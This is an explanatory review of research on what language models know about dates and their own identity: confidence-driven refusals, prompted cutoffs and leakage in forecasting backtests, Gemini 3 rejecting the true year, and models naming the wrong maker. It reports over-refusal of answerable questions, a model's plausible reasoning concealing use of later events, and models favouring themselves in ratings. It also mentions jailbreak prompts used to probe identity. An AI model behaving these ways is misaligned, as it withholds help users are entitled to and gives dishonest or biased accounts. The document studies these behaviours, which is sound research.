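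Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide the strongest evidence for such a threshold. They gave GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model, Gemma 3 27B and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, and recorded each model's confidence in its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, which let the model decline to answer. This time they also told the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

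The less confident a model had been in the first round, the more likely it was to decline in the second. Confidence had roughly ten times as much effect as the other factors the researchers tested, such as topic and question type.

The team also changed Gemma's internal activations. They compared its activations on questions it answered with high and low confidence, then added the difference to the network while it processed new questions. Raising confidence made the model decline less often, and lowering it made the model decline more often, so confidence helped cause the decision.

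Several of FinDendro's results fit this account. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were much more accurate on facts they claimed to know. Choosing between similar prices lowers a model's confidence, which would also explain why models so often deny knowing share prices. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions in the test by Kumaran and colleagues, too few for them to analyse. This is consistent with a low confidence threshold for answering, which would explain why the closely related Llama 3.3 70B over-claims.

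The wording of the question also changes how often models claim knowledge. One version of FinDendro asks the model to "predict" the value and omits the instruction to choose "I do not know" when unsure. With that wording, Llama-3.3-70B's claim rate rose from 48% to 63% and GPT-4o's from 20% to 33%, while GPT-5's barely changed, from 38% to 39%. The models had the same knowledge in both cases, so for some of them the threshold for claiming knowledge seems to depend on the wording.

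DeepSeek-V3.2 fits less well, because it was only slightly more accurate on the facts it claimed to know than on those it denied knowing. Its confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy on these facts, or its claims may depend on something other than confidence. FinDendro doesn't measure confidence, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities or estimate GPT-5's threshold.

#### How training can raise the threshold

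Training a model to admit ignorance can also make it refuse questions it could answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) measured this in Qwen-2.5-7B. One form of refusal training raised the share of questions the model refused from 2.7% to 19.0%. It also raised the model's over-refusal score, which measures how often the model refuses questions whose answers it knows, from 0 to 0.105.

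Some models may decline to answer by default, as Anthropic found in a study of Claude. Such a model would need some internal sign that it knows a fact before it answers, and a rare fact might not produce a strong enough sign.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) shows that a model's internal signal marking a person or thing as unknown can be wrong. The researchers found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening it made the chat version of the model refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. The refusals didn't come from missing knowledge, because the change removed no facts from the model's weights.

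Only a small part of a network may control the decision to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the decision by comparing the model's score for the likeliest word that would begin an answer with its score for the likeliest word that would begin a refusal:

margin = highest score for starting an answer − highest score for starting a refusal

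A positive margin means that the model prefers to answer. The researchers found that this margin depended mainly on a small set of components, typically about 5% of those they examined. A simple classifier trained on the activity of these components decided whether to answer more accurately than the models did, and refused answerable questions 2.5 times less often. The models therefore contained information about whether they could answer a question, but didn't fully use it when deciding. The test questions included reading passages and problems with no definite answer, so the result may not fully apply to facts tied to particular dates.

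#### Differences between developers' models

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer or qualify their answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the models' cutoffs, obscure facts, and details removed from a document. The rate of declined or qualified answers ranged from 28% for GPT-4o mini to 86% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the four Claude models had the four highest rates. These responses were counted automatically, and human checks of 560 of them showed that the count was about 14 percentage points too low on average, so the individual figures are rough.

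A high refusal rate could mean that a model recognises the limits of its knowledge or that it refuses too much. Şenol and colleagues could separate these explanations only for the document questions, which they asked again with the missing detail restored. In 96% of cases, the models declined to answer when the detail was missing and answered correctly when it was there. The study has no similar comparison for events after the cutoff. Adding questions about similar events from before each model's cutoff would show whether a model that refuses questions about later events also refuses questions about events it knows.

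## Does telling a model the date change what it knows?

A prompt that begins "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" does not change the model's weights, so its stored knowledge stays the same. Researchers who test forecasts on past events often use such a line, hoping that the model will ignore what it learned about later events. Comparing the model's answers with and without the line therefore shows the effect of the instruction.

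### Claims and answers under a past date

Qian and colleagues made this comparison on all 2,226 FinDendro facts. In the "predict" version of the test, a model marks each answer as already known or as a prediction. They repeated this version with an instruction to answer as if it were the last day of the month before.

| Model | Claims to know, no date given | Claims to know, past date | Correct, no date given | Correct, past date |
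|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 53% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68% | 45% | 38% | 41% |

GPT-5 almost stopped claiming knowledge, yet it chose the right value about as often as before. Its denials follow the instruction, since nobody on 31 May could have known the inflation rate for June. But a model that really lacked this knowledge would have made many more mistakes. On facts from before its measured cutoff, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those predictions were correct. On facts from after the cutoff, it was right only 39% of the time.

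DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to already know outcomes more often when it was told a past date, even though those outcomes would still have been in the future on that date. Qian and colleagues don't explain the rise. The model's accuracy hardly changed either, so its claims were no more reliable than GPT-5's as a sign of what it knew.

### The stated year and the implied year

A system prompt can also change the year a model says it is without changing the year its verb tenses imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues told models "The current year is [year]" for every year from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model with ordinary fine-tuning repeated the exact year 50.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples with a year in the system prompt, it did so 94.6% of the time.

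The associative year, the one implied by verb tense, matched the year given in the prompt in 1.4% of cases for the first version and 1.7% for the second. It always fell between 2019 and 2030. If told that the year is 1950, such a model will usually repeat 1950 but still treat 1990 as the past.

Some larger models respond more.

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Implied year matches the prompt |
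|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The smallest Qwen model's 0.3% is one match in 351, which is what a model would score if its implied year never moved. The largest Qwen model matched more than half the time, so the resistance seen in OLMo 2 isn't universal. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 2B Qwen model matched 36.2% of the time, while the 4B and 9B models matched only about 1% of the time. These figures count only exact matches, so they don't show how far the implied year moved when it missed.

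Editing the weights directly also changed the stated year and the implied year separately. Van Adrichem and colleagues used one editing method, ROME, to change the year that the small OLMo 2 model states as the current one. The edited model stated each of the eight target years, from 1988 to 2223, but its implied year stayed between 2020 and 2023. They used another method, MEMIT, to change the links between years and verb tenses. This moved the implied year to within six years of every target, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

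Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years controlled the year a model states well, but only partly controlled the year its writing implies. It worked for targets of 2029 and 2041, but for 1988 and 2223 the implied year stayed near 2020. A developer who updates the date a model gives may therefore find that the rest of its writing still implies an earlier year.

### Where a prompted cutoff works

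A prompt can go further than giving the date and tell the model to act as if its training had ended on a given day. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*. The models changed their answers as intended on 82.5% of questions about facts that had changed, such as who the US president is, and on 70.0% of questions about word meanings. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.

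Success fell to 19.2% when a later event affected the answer but wasn't mentioned in the question. For example, a model with a cutoff in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 hadn't happened yet. Such cases matter most for forecasting. The question about the president requires little forgetting, since a model can treat "cutoff in 2022" as "answer for 2022" and name Joe Biden from ordinary historical knowledge.

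Having a model first restate its cutoff in one sentence and then recall relevant facts with their years can help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), this raised GPT-4o's success on the questions about indirect effects from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling the model to think step by step lowered its success to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the later events.

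The percentages depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. If any change of answer counts as success, GPT-4o scored 14% with the same instruction in Gao and colleagues' test and 57% in that of Asai and colleagues, who used a filtered version of the same question set.

The gap between the stated date and the event matters too. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) told three models from 2024 that it was some time before an unpredictable event, such as the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, then asked for the event's exact date. They counted any correct date as a leak. When explicitly told not to use later information, GPT-4o leaked 38% of the dates if the stated date was a week before the event, but only 3.5% if it was a year before. Gemini 1.5 Pro still leaked 72% at a year's distance. That figure fell to 4% when the researchers replaced the explicit instruction with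 a request to check its first answer for later information.

Reducing leaks doesn't always make a model's answers closer to what someone would have said at the time. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for share prices a year ahead, the explicit instruction cut the rate of suspiciously accurate answers from 87% to 7%, but the average distance between the model's answers and human analysts' forecasts rose from 72 to 491. For lists of research papers published before a given date, no prompt brought leakage below 38%.

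### A date can bring memories back

A model's explanation may not reveal a leak. In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested for leaks by comparing forecasts instead. They gave a model the current US interest rate, inflation and growth, told it to use no other knowledge from the past three years, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. Then they repeated the prompt with the same figures and cutoff, but said it was February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give the same spread of forecasts both times.

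The researchers collected 100 forecasts for each version at 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed the test. When the figures for November 2008 carried their real date, the models usually identified the start of a recession and made lower forecasts than when the same figures were dated 2030. With the figures for May 2021, they forecast higher growth under the real date because they identified the recovery from the pandemic.

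Kimi-K2 often openly cited events after the cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.1's use of later events was harder to detect. It gave a plausible argument that recession was a bigger danger than inflation because growth was 0.8% and interest rates were already low. When given the same figures for 2030, it rated inflation the bigger danger.

A model might also treat some years differently for reasons unrelated to memory. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff near the models' release dates and varied the forecast date up to 2035. In most cases the forecasts changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates, though Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month. The models could also have mistaken the forecast date for the cutoff, so the researchers ran a second version in which the two dates were the same. All three models failed that as well. Given the figures for August 2008, Qwen3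 justified its inflation forecast for the following year by citing the collapse in oil prices that came in late 2008.

A false date can even make a model recall events that don't fit the data. In another part of HindsightBench, Jia labelled economic data with a date 66 months away from the true one and asked models for trading ideas. With all six models from the 2026 generation and four of the five from 2025, a date from a crisis produced more pessimistic ideas even when the figures came from another period. None of the three 2024 models with usable results showed the effect. Telling a newer model that it is September 2008 can therefore prompt it to use what it learned about the crash that followed.

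### Refusing to believe a true date

Models usually go along with a false past date, but they may reject a true date that falls after their training data. In November 2025, shortly before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its pretraining data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It accused him of trickery. In a post on X quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, Karpathy wrote that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". Once it could look up the date, it accepted it and, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, described "a massive case of temporal shock".

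These reports all concern one conversation, but other users saw similar behaviour. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. The summary of the model's reasoning described the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". Google DeepMind's fine-tuning experiment traced doubts about the year 2026 to the answers a model learned to imitate, which suggests that models can learn this habit in training.

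Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge of the news dropped sharply in December 2024, so it would have known little about 2025. But any model used after its training ends will lack knowledge of the present, so this gap is no reason to reject the date. The search results, like Karpathy's messages, were only text in the conversation and didn't change the model's weights, but the model treated them as more reliable.

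### The cost in forecasting tests

When economists *backtest* a model by asking it to forecast past events, its memory of the outcomes can be mistaken for forecasting skill. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore all information after 2010 and forecast whether quarterly US growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before the artificial cutoff and 98.0% for quarters after it. For quarters after its real cutoff of October 2023, accuracy was 40%, a rough figure because only about eight quarters had passed when the researchers finished the paper in December 2025.

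They also give a general argument against such tests. Let θ be the weights of a model trained on all available text, and θ_t the weights that the same training would have produced from text up to date *t*. The economist wants to know

answer(θ_t, question)

but can observe only

answer(θ, question)

A model's correct answer could come from forecasting skill or from memory. If a prompted cutoff made the model less accurate, that wouldn't show which one it had used, because the model might only be imitating a worse forecaster. The high success rates for prompted cutoffs have the same weakness, because a changed answer doesn't show that the supposedly forgotten fact has stopped influencing the model.

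The argument doesn't apply to some uses of a model on old text, such as finding a company's name in a document, where knowing the future makes no difference. But that knowledge could change how a model judges the tone of a 2007 article about housing. Removing names and dates from the text offers limited protection. GPT-4o was given an earnings call with its names, numbers, places and dates removed, and it still identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and gave the correct quarter of 2018.

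Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured the effect on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They scored each forecast with the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to an event, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The researchers tested nine models on about 200 questions settled before every model's stated cutoff and about 275 settled after all of them. When the prompt didn't specify a cutoff, the models did much better on the earlier questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 reduced this gap by 48%. The reduction was 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events such as elections is harder to suppress.

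The earlier questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose stated cutoff came after most of these questions, scored 0.136 (lower is better), compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose cutoff came before them. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.23. Memory is therefore a better explanation than easier questions or greater skill.

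The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that reasoning models handled indirect effects much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of those questions, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models had larger gaps than other models, although 98.8% of their written reasoning avoided referring to later information. The studies measured different things, and a reasoning model may be good at working out what someone in 2018 would have expected while its probabilities are still skewed towards what happened.

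Part of the difficulty may be that networks don't store facts with a clear date attached. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past US growth figures. Its estimates mixed the numbers first published with later revisions, whichever one the researchers asked for. Much of a model's training text doesn't make clear which version of a figure it refers to. A model told to ignore later information then has to separate facts that it may have learned as one.

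### Remedies and their limits

Testing a model on events after its knowledge ends avoids the problem. The test period can start at a measured cutoff plus a margin for error or, more strictly, at the model's release date. Qian and colleagues warn that a measured cutoff doesn't prove that a later period is free of leaks.

Either choice leaves few events to test. A model that guessed at random would get at least six of eight yes-or-no quarterly forecasts right about 14% of the time, so a good score over two years proves little. Comparing several models makes the shortage worse, because every question has to be about events after the latest cutoff among them. Even a clean test isn't perfectly comparable to a test on past events. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that a model has background knowledge of the policies and debates of earlier years that it lacks for the months after its training. Web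 search can supply some of this background, but careless searching can introduce new errors.

Researchers can also ask about events that haven't happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does a version of this by having models estimate economic figures before their official release. This removes the risk that a model remembers the outcome, but researchers must wait for the results and can't use the method to study earlier crises.

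The most direct way to obtain the missing θ_t is to train a model only on text written before the chosen date. Developers have trained TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT this way. However, repeating the training for many dates is expensive, and the versions that Qian and colleagues tested are the very small models that scored no better than chance on FinDendro. Their forecasts would be weak evidence of how a much larger model would have done with the same information.

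## How often do models name the wrong maker or version?

In 2023, Google's Gemini Pro told users in Chinese that it was Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. 21CTO's *Why Did Google's Gemini‑Pro Claim to Be Baidu's Model in Chinese Chats?* reports that one user got this answer with no earlier conversation on Poe, a site that offers many companies' models. The model also named Baidu's Li Yanhong as its founder.

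*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a conversation in Chinese in which Google's chatbot Bard made the same mistake. The user asked whether Baidu had developed it, and Bard said yes. It denied that Google had, and stuck to its answer when the user switched to English. This is weaker evidence than Gemini Pro's unprompted claim because the user had supplied Baidu's name.

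In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which often called itself ChatGPT. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT* quotes a test by Lucas Beyer in which the model called itself ChatGPT in five of eight answers and DeepSeek-V3 in the other three. EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* reports that the model also gave instructions for OpenAI's API when asked about DeepSeek's.

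In 2026, users reported that two more Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, had introduced themselves as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes a test of both models with an empty system prompt. GLM 5.2 named itself correctly in all ten answers. That doesn't disprove the users' reports, because a model that gave the wrong name 10% of the time would still have about a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude in four of ten answers on 17 July. Three days later it didn't claim to be Claude in any of 40 answers, and the researchers suspect that Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers.

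### The first systematic count

People report these cases because the answers are strange, so we can't tell from them how common the error is. Li and colleagues made the first systematic count. They tested 27 models, 17 of them from Chinese companies, and found identity confusion in seven (26%).

The researchers collected identity questions from the web and had a language model reword them and add more, for a total of 77. They asked some of them in a language foreign to the model being tested, such as Chinese for an American model. A language model then checked each answer for six kinds of error, and the session ended at the first error.

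| Kind of confusion | Example |
|---|---|
| Self-identification | GPT-4 says that it is GPT-3 |
| Reference | The model gives a link to another company's API |
| Capabilities | The model claims an ability it lacks, such as medical diagnosis |
| Profile | The model describes its purpose or background wrongly or vaguely |
| Relationship | The model claims a tie to a company that had no part in making it |
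| Creation | The model names the wrong company as its creator |

Creation confusion made up 63.13% of the cases. Seven sessions that each ended at the first error couldn't produce that percentage, so the researchers must have counted a larger number of cases, such as answers from repeated runs. They saw almost no self-identification or reference errors, and suggest that developers had fixed these after earlier publicity. Users had previously caught iFlytek's Spark naming OpenAI as its maker, but it now answered every identity question with the same introduction, which gave its own name and maker.

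The 25.93% figure is only a rough guide to how many models give a wrong name. The definition is broad, since a model can show confusion about its capabilities or profile without naming another model or company. The sample is also small enough that one more confused model would have raised the share by almost four percentage points. It is uneven too, with three versions of Spark and three sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model that was never a chat assistant.

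#### The survey on trust

Li and colleagues also surveyed people who use language models, and kept 208 valid responses. Participants chose the tasks they used a model for, such as writing or education. They then imagined models with various faults and chose the tasks they would still give to each one.

| Imagined fault | Fall in the number of tasks chosen |
|---|---|
| The model says that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 | 13.7% |
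| The model answers the same question inconsistently | 28.3% |
| The model names the wrong company as its creator | 35.5% |
| The model claims to be another model | 36.4% |
| The model gives another model's API link | 40.6% |

Each of the six kinds of identity confusion reduced the total by more than either ordinary fault did. The number of people willing to use the model for education fell the most, by 62% to 67%, while the number willing to use it for entertainment rose. About half the participants said identity confusion made them disappointed with the model's developer, and 29% said it didn't change their attitude. About 30% thought plagiarism was the likely cause, but the researchers attribute the confusion to hallucination.

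Participants were reacting to imagined errors, and people may behave differently when a useful assistant actually gets its name wrong. The questionnaire also lists the two ordinary faults first, so participants who followed that order may have lost some trust before they reached the identity questions.

### What indirect questions bring out

A model that has learned a set reply to "Who are you?" may still name another company when the question comes in a less familiar form. Krishna and Jain (2026) tested this on 16 models in *STEMMA*. They wrote 12 prompts, three of them with images, that hid questions about the model's name, maker or country inside stories, puzzles and pretexts.

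Each prompt began ten separate conversations, which made 120 per model, or 90 for models that can't take images. One AI agent put the question and another checked whether the model had committed itself to an answer. If it hadn't, the first agent asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last. A third agent then read the whole conversation and gave one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
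|---|---|
| 0 | The model identified itself correctly |
| 1 | The model directly claimed a wrong identity |
| 2 | The model gave a wrong identity indirectly, as a hedged guess or in role play |
| −1 | The model gave no clear identity |

If *n*(*k*) is the number of conversations with verdict *k*, the two scores are

strict score = *n*(1) / [*n*(−1) + *n*(0) + *n*(1) + *n*(2)]

lenient score = [*n*(1) + *n*(2)] / [*n*(−1) + *n*(0) + *n*(1) + *n*(2)]

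MiniMax-M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, claimed a wrong identity directly in 74 of its 90 conversations and indirectly in another 12. Its strict score is therefore 82% and its lenient score 96%, the highest in the test. The models differed widely, as the table shows. Some of the table's figures are sums of the paper's results for individual prompts.

| Model | Strict score | Lenient score |
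|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% | 92% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66% | 81% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 11% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 1% | 1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 0% | 0% |

Scores fell sharply from one version to the next for Kimi and Qwen, and by 20 percentage points for MiniMax. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the newer versions more thoroughly on their identity, but they did not test this.

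A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can identify itself correctly, because a model that always avoids the question also scores 0%. The boundary between the strict and lenient scores is also uncertain, because the researchers checked some of the verdicts by hand and found that the judging agent had not separated direct from indirect claims consistently. The lenient score avoids this problem, but it can count a company named in a piece of fiction, which may not be a claim about the model at all.

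The scores also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite never directly claimed a wrong identity on seven of the 12 prompts, but did so at least 80% of the time on four others. Its overall strict score of 34% averages these results, and a different set of prompts could have put it near zero or near 100%.

Krishna and Jain also tried a cheaper version of the test that favours the prompts that work best. After two conversations with each prompt, it chooses the next prompt *i* with probability

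P(*i*) = exp(*r*ᵢ / 0.5) / Σ exp(*r*ⱼ / 0.5)

Here *r* is the share of a prompt's conversations so far in which the model gave a wrong identity. A prompt that has always led to a wrong identity is about 7.4 times as likely to be selected as one that never has. Selecting prompts this way finds errors efficiently, but it tends to overstate how often a model would make them across the full set of prompts.

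### Direct questions to newer models

Models also give wrong names when asked plain questions, though less often. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a sweep from March 2026 in which 102 models each got 56 requests with no system prompt. The requests included questions such as "What is your name?", Chinese translations, and simple greetings. The post counts 38 models that identified as a different model at least once, though its introduction gives 36.

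DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39% and Step 3.5 Flash at 27%. Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Flash identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave its release date as April 2024, which is actually the knowledge cutoff Anthropic states for that model. The sweep searched for other names in the models' written reasoning as well as their replies, so its rates may include some cases where the wrong name never appeared in the reply.

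The largest count comes from *Data Explorer* by ZenMux, a company that gives developers access to many models. It covers 50,700 answers to "Who are you?" in ten languages from 48 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 4. The models named the right maker in 84.5% of answers and another maker in 8.2%. In the rest, they refused to answer or named no maker.

Three models, from DeepSeek, Meituan and Tencent, produced about 55% of the wrong names. Sixteen of the 48 models named the right maker every time, including all three Google models and the newest three from Anthropic. The 8.2% average is therefore of little use for choosing a model.

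Newer versions of Kimi and Qwen were better at naming their maker, but DeepSeek's Flash model got worse. V4 Flash named the right maker in 96.6% of answers, while V4.1 Flash did so in 8.4% and named OpenAI in 77.1%.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The same model can do well in one test and badly in another.

| Model | Direct questions, March 2026 sweep | Indirect questions, Krishna and Jain (strict score) | "Who are you?", ZenMux |
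|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 61% | Not tested |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 27% | 66% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | Not reported | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | Excluded | 34% | 0% |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers count. Li and colleagues report the share of *models* that made at least one error, while ZenMux reports the share of *answers* that were wrong. A model that errs in 1% of its answers has a 43% chance of making at least one error in 56 independent attempts:

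1 − 0.99⁵⁶ ≈ 0.43

The 38 of 102 models flagged in the sweep can therefore include many that nearly always get their names right. A longer test would probably flag more models, even if the models made mistakes no more often.

Small changes in wording also affect the results. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* cites a study in which Ryan Greenblatt found that most of Kimi K3's claims to be Claude came from a single phrasing. Leading questions can push models toward a wrong answer or the right one. The question to Bard about Baidu suggested a wrong answer, while one question in the March sweep gave each model its correct name and asked whether it was that model.

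Language has an even larger effect on some models. Tencent's Hy3 preview named the right maker in 98.2% of its answers in simplified Chinese and 0.9% of those in French. Claude Opus 4.8 was right every time in English but only 67.3% of the time in simplified Chinese. In the March sweep, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong names only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in reply to one question and a DeepSeek model in reply to another.

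A system prompt can hide a model's error about its identity or cause one. The March sweep left out 25 models, including ByteDance's Seed models, because every available provider added hidden instructions. Such instructions could explain why Seed-2.0-Lite did so well in the ZenMux test, but nobody has shown that they do. In the July 2026 tests of GLM and Kimi, the researchers also gave seven models a one-line system prompt naming another identity. In 29 of 38 model-identity combinations, the model accepted the new name at least 90% of the time. The models' stated cutoff dates also changed to match their new names.

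Tests also differ in how they treat answers that name no maker. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named the right maker in 87.8% of its answers to ZenMux and never named another company. The three models from inclusionAI named their maker only 30.4% of the time, mostly because they named no maker. Counting every answer without the right name as an error would greatly overstate how often these models name the wrong maker.

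### Wrong maker and wrong version

Users of GPT-4's API reported in 2023 that it called itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues count these version errors as identity confusion, along with Gemini Pro's claim to be Baidu's model.

None of the four counts gives a separate rate for wrong versions. Krishna and Jain told their judging agent each model's exact version, but gave it no rule for an answer that named the right company but the wrong version. The March sweep searched for the names of other model families and companies, so it would not have caught GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3.5. ZenMux scores only whether the model names the right maker.

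This is why Claude Opus 5.5 can score 100% with ZenMux even though Variengien found that the latest Claude models don't know their version without a system prompt. A test of version errors would have to score the maker, family, tier and version separately. Until someone runs one on a large scale, we can't assume that a model that names the right company also gives the right version number.

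## Why do models take another company's name, and does it show copying?

When a model names another company as its maker, its developer may have copied that company's model, as people often suspect. The model can also give a wrong name because its prompt contains no name, because its developer did little to teach it one, or because its pretraining text contained many answers from another assistant. Several of these causes can act on the same model, which makes them hard to separate.

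### No name in the prompt

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were. They asked each model 20 times through the API, with no system prompt. GPT-4o usually said it was based on Claude 2.0. It denied being Claude only once, when it called itself GPT-3. Gemini usually said it was Claude and that Anthropic had trained it.

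The question was leading, because it assumed the model was Claude. When the researchers simply asked each model what it was, GPT-4o usually said it was based on GPT-4. Gemini usually said Google had trained it, though it never gave its own name. GPT-4o also usually denied being Gemini. Both models had evidently learned something about their makers, but not firmly enough to reject the assumption that they were Claude.

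On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o corrected the same question every time. The researchers got it to repeat the site's system prompt, which began by identifying the model as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI.

Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better without a prompt. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 named the right family in 314 of 320 answers, counting those to the leading questions. Reasoning may have helped them notice the false assumption, but their developers may also have given them more identity training, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

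#### What one line in the prompt can do

The same researchers tested whether a name in the prompt affects more than how the model introduces itself. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of positive and negative words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. The table shows how often the model matched its own name with positive words and the rival's name with negative ones. A model with no preference would score 50%.

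| Condition | GPT-4o, against Gemini | GPT-4o, against Claude | Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat website | 98% | 90% | Not tested | Not tested |
| API, no system prompt | 53% | 51% | Not tested | Not tested |
| API, prompt gives the true name | 94% | 91% | 99% | 90% |
| API, prompt gives the rival's name | 0.2% | 0.4% | 56% | 12% |

GPT-4o showed no preference through the API until it was given a single line stating its identity. A line stating a false identity reversed the preference in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Gemini's preference for its own name over GPT fell to a level that chance could explain.

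GPT-4o also took on an invented name. When a prompt called it Kingo, a model from "Ramp AI", it favoured its real name only 0.1% of the time. Kingo doesn't exist, so no developer could have trained GPT-4o on its answers. A model can therefore take on a name from its prompt without any connection to the named company.

The effect extended to advice. In 20 of 24 comparisons, models rating job candidates, security software and medical chatbots gave significantly higher ratings to the option that favoured or used the model named in the prompt. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Lehr and colleagues argue that the models are not merely playing a role, partly because an instruction to stay neutral barely reduced the bias. That test isn't decisive, since a model could keep playing the role and fail to be neutral.

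An empty prompt explains why a model can give a wrong name, but we have to look at their training to explain why so many models say ChatGPT or Claude when the question mentions neither.

### Little identity training

Post-training can teach a model its name, so that the model no longer needs the prompt to supply it. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of post-training in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* by asking models about their makers with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's training. The table shows how often each model claimed to be another known model, before and after post-training.

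| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Post-training almost eliminated the wrong names in Alibaba's Qwen models and cut them by more than half in Meta's Llama models. It can reduce wrong names even in a model that learned a great deal from another company's assistant. Microsoft designed its Phi-4 model to learn from the outputs of GPT models, yet Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, as its maker. Lee and colleagues infer that Microsoft carefully prepared the identity examples.

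Training a model for other purposes doesn't necessarily correct the name it gives. DeepSeek developed its reasoning model R1 from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, and R1 gave a wrong name in 29% of attempts, compared with 25% for V3. Lee and colleagues suggest that R1 received little additional identity training.

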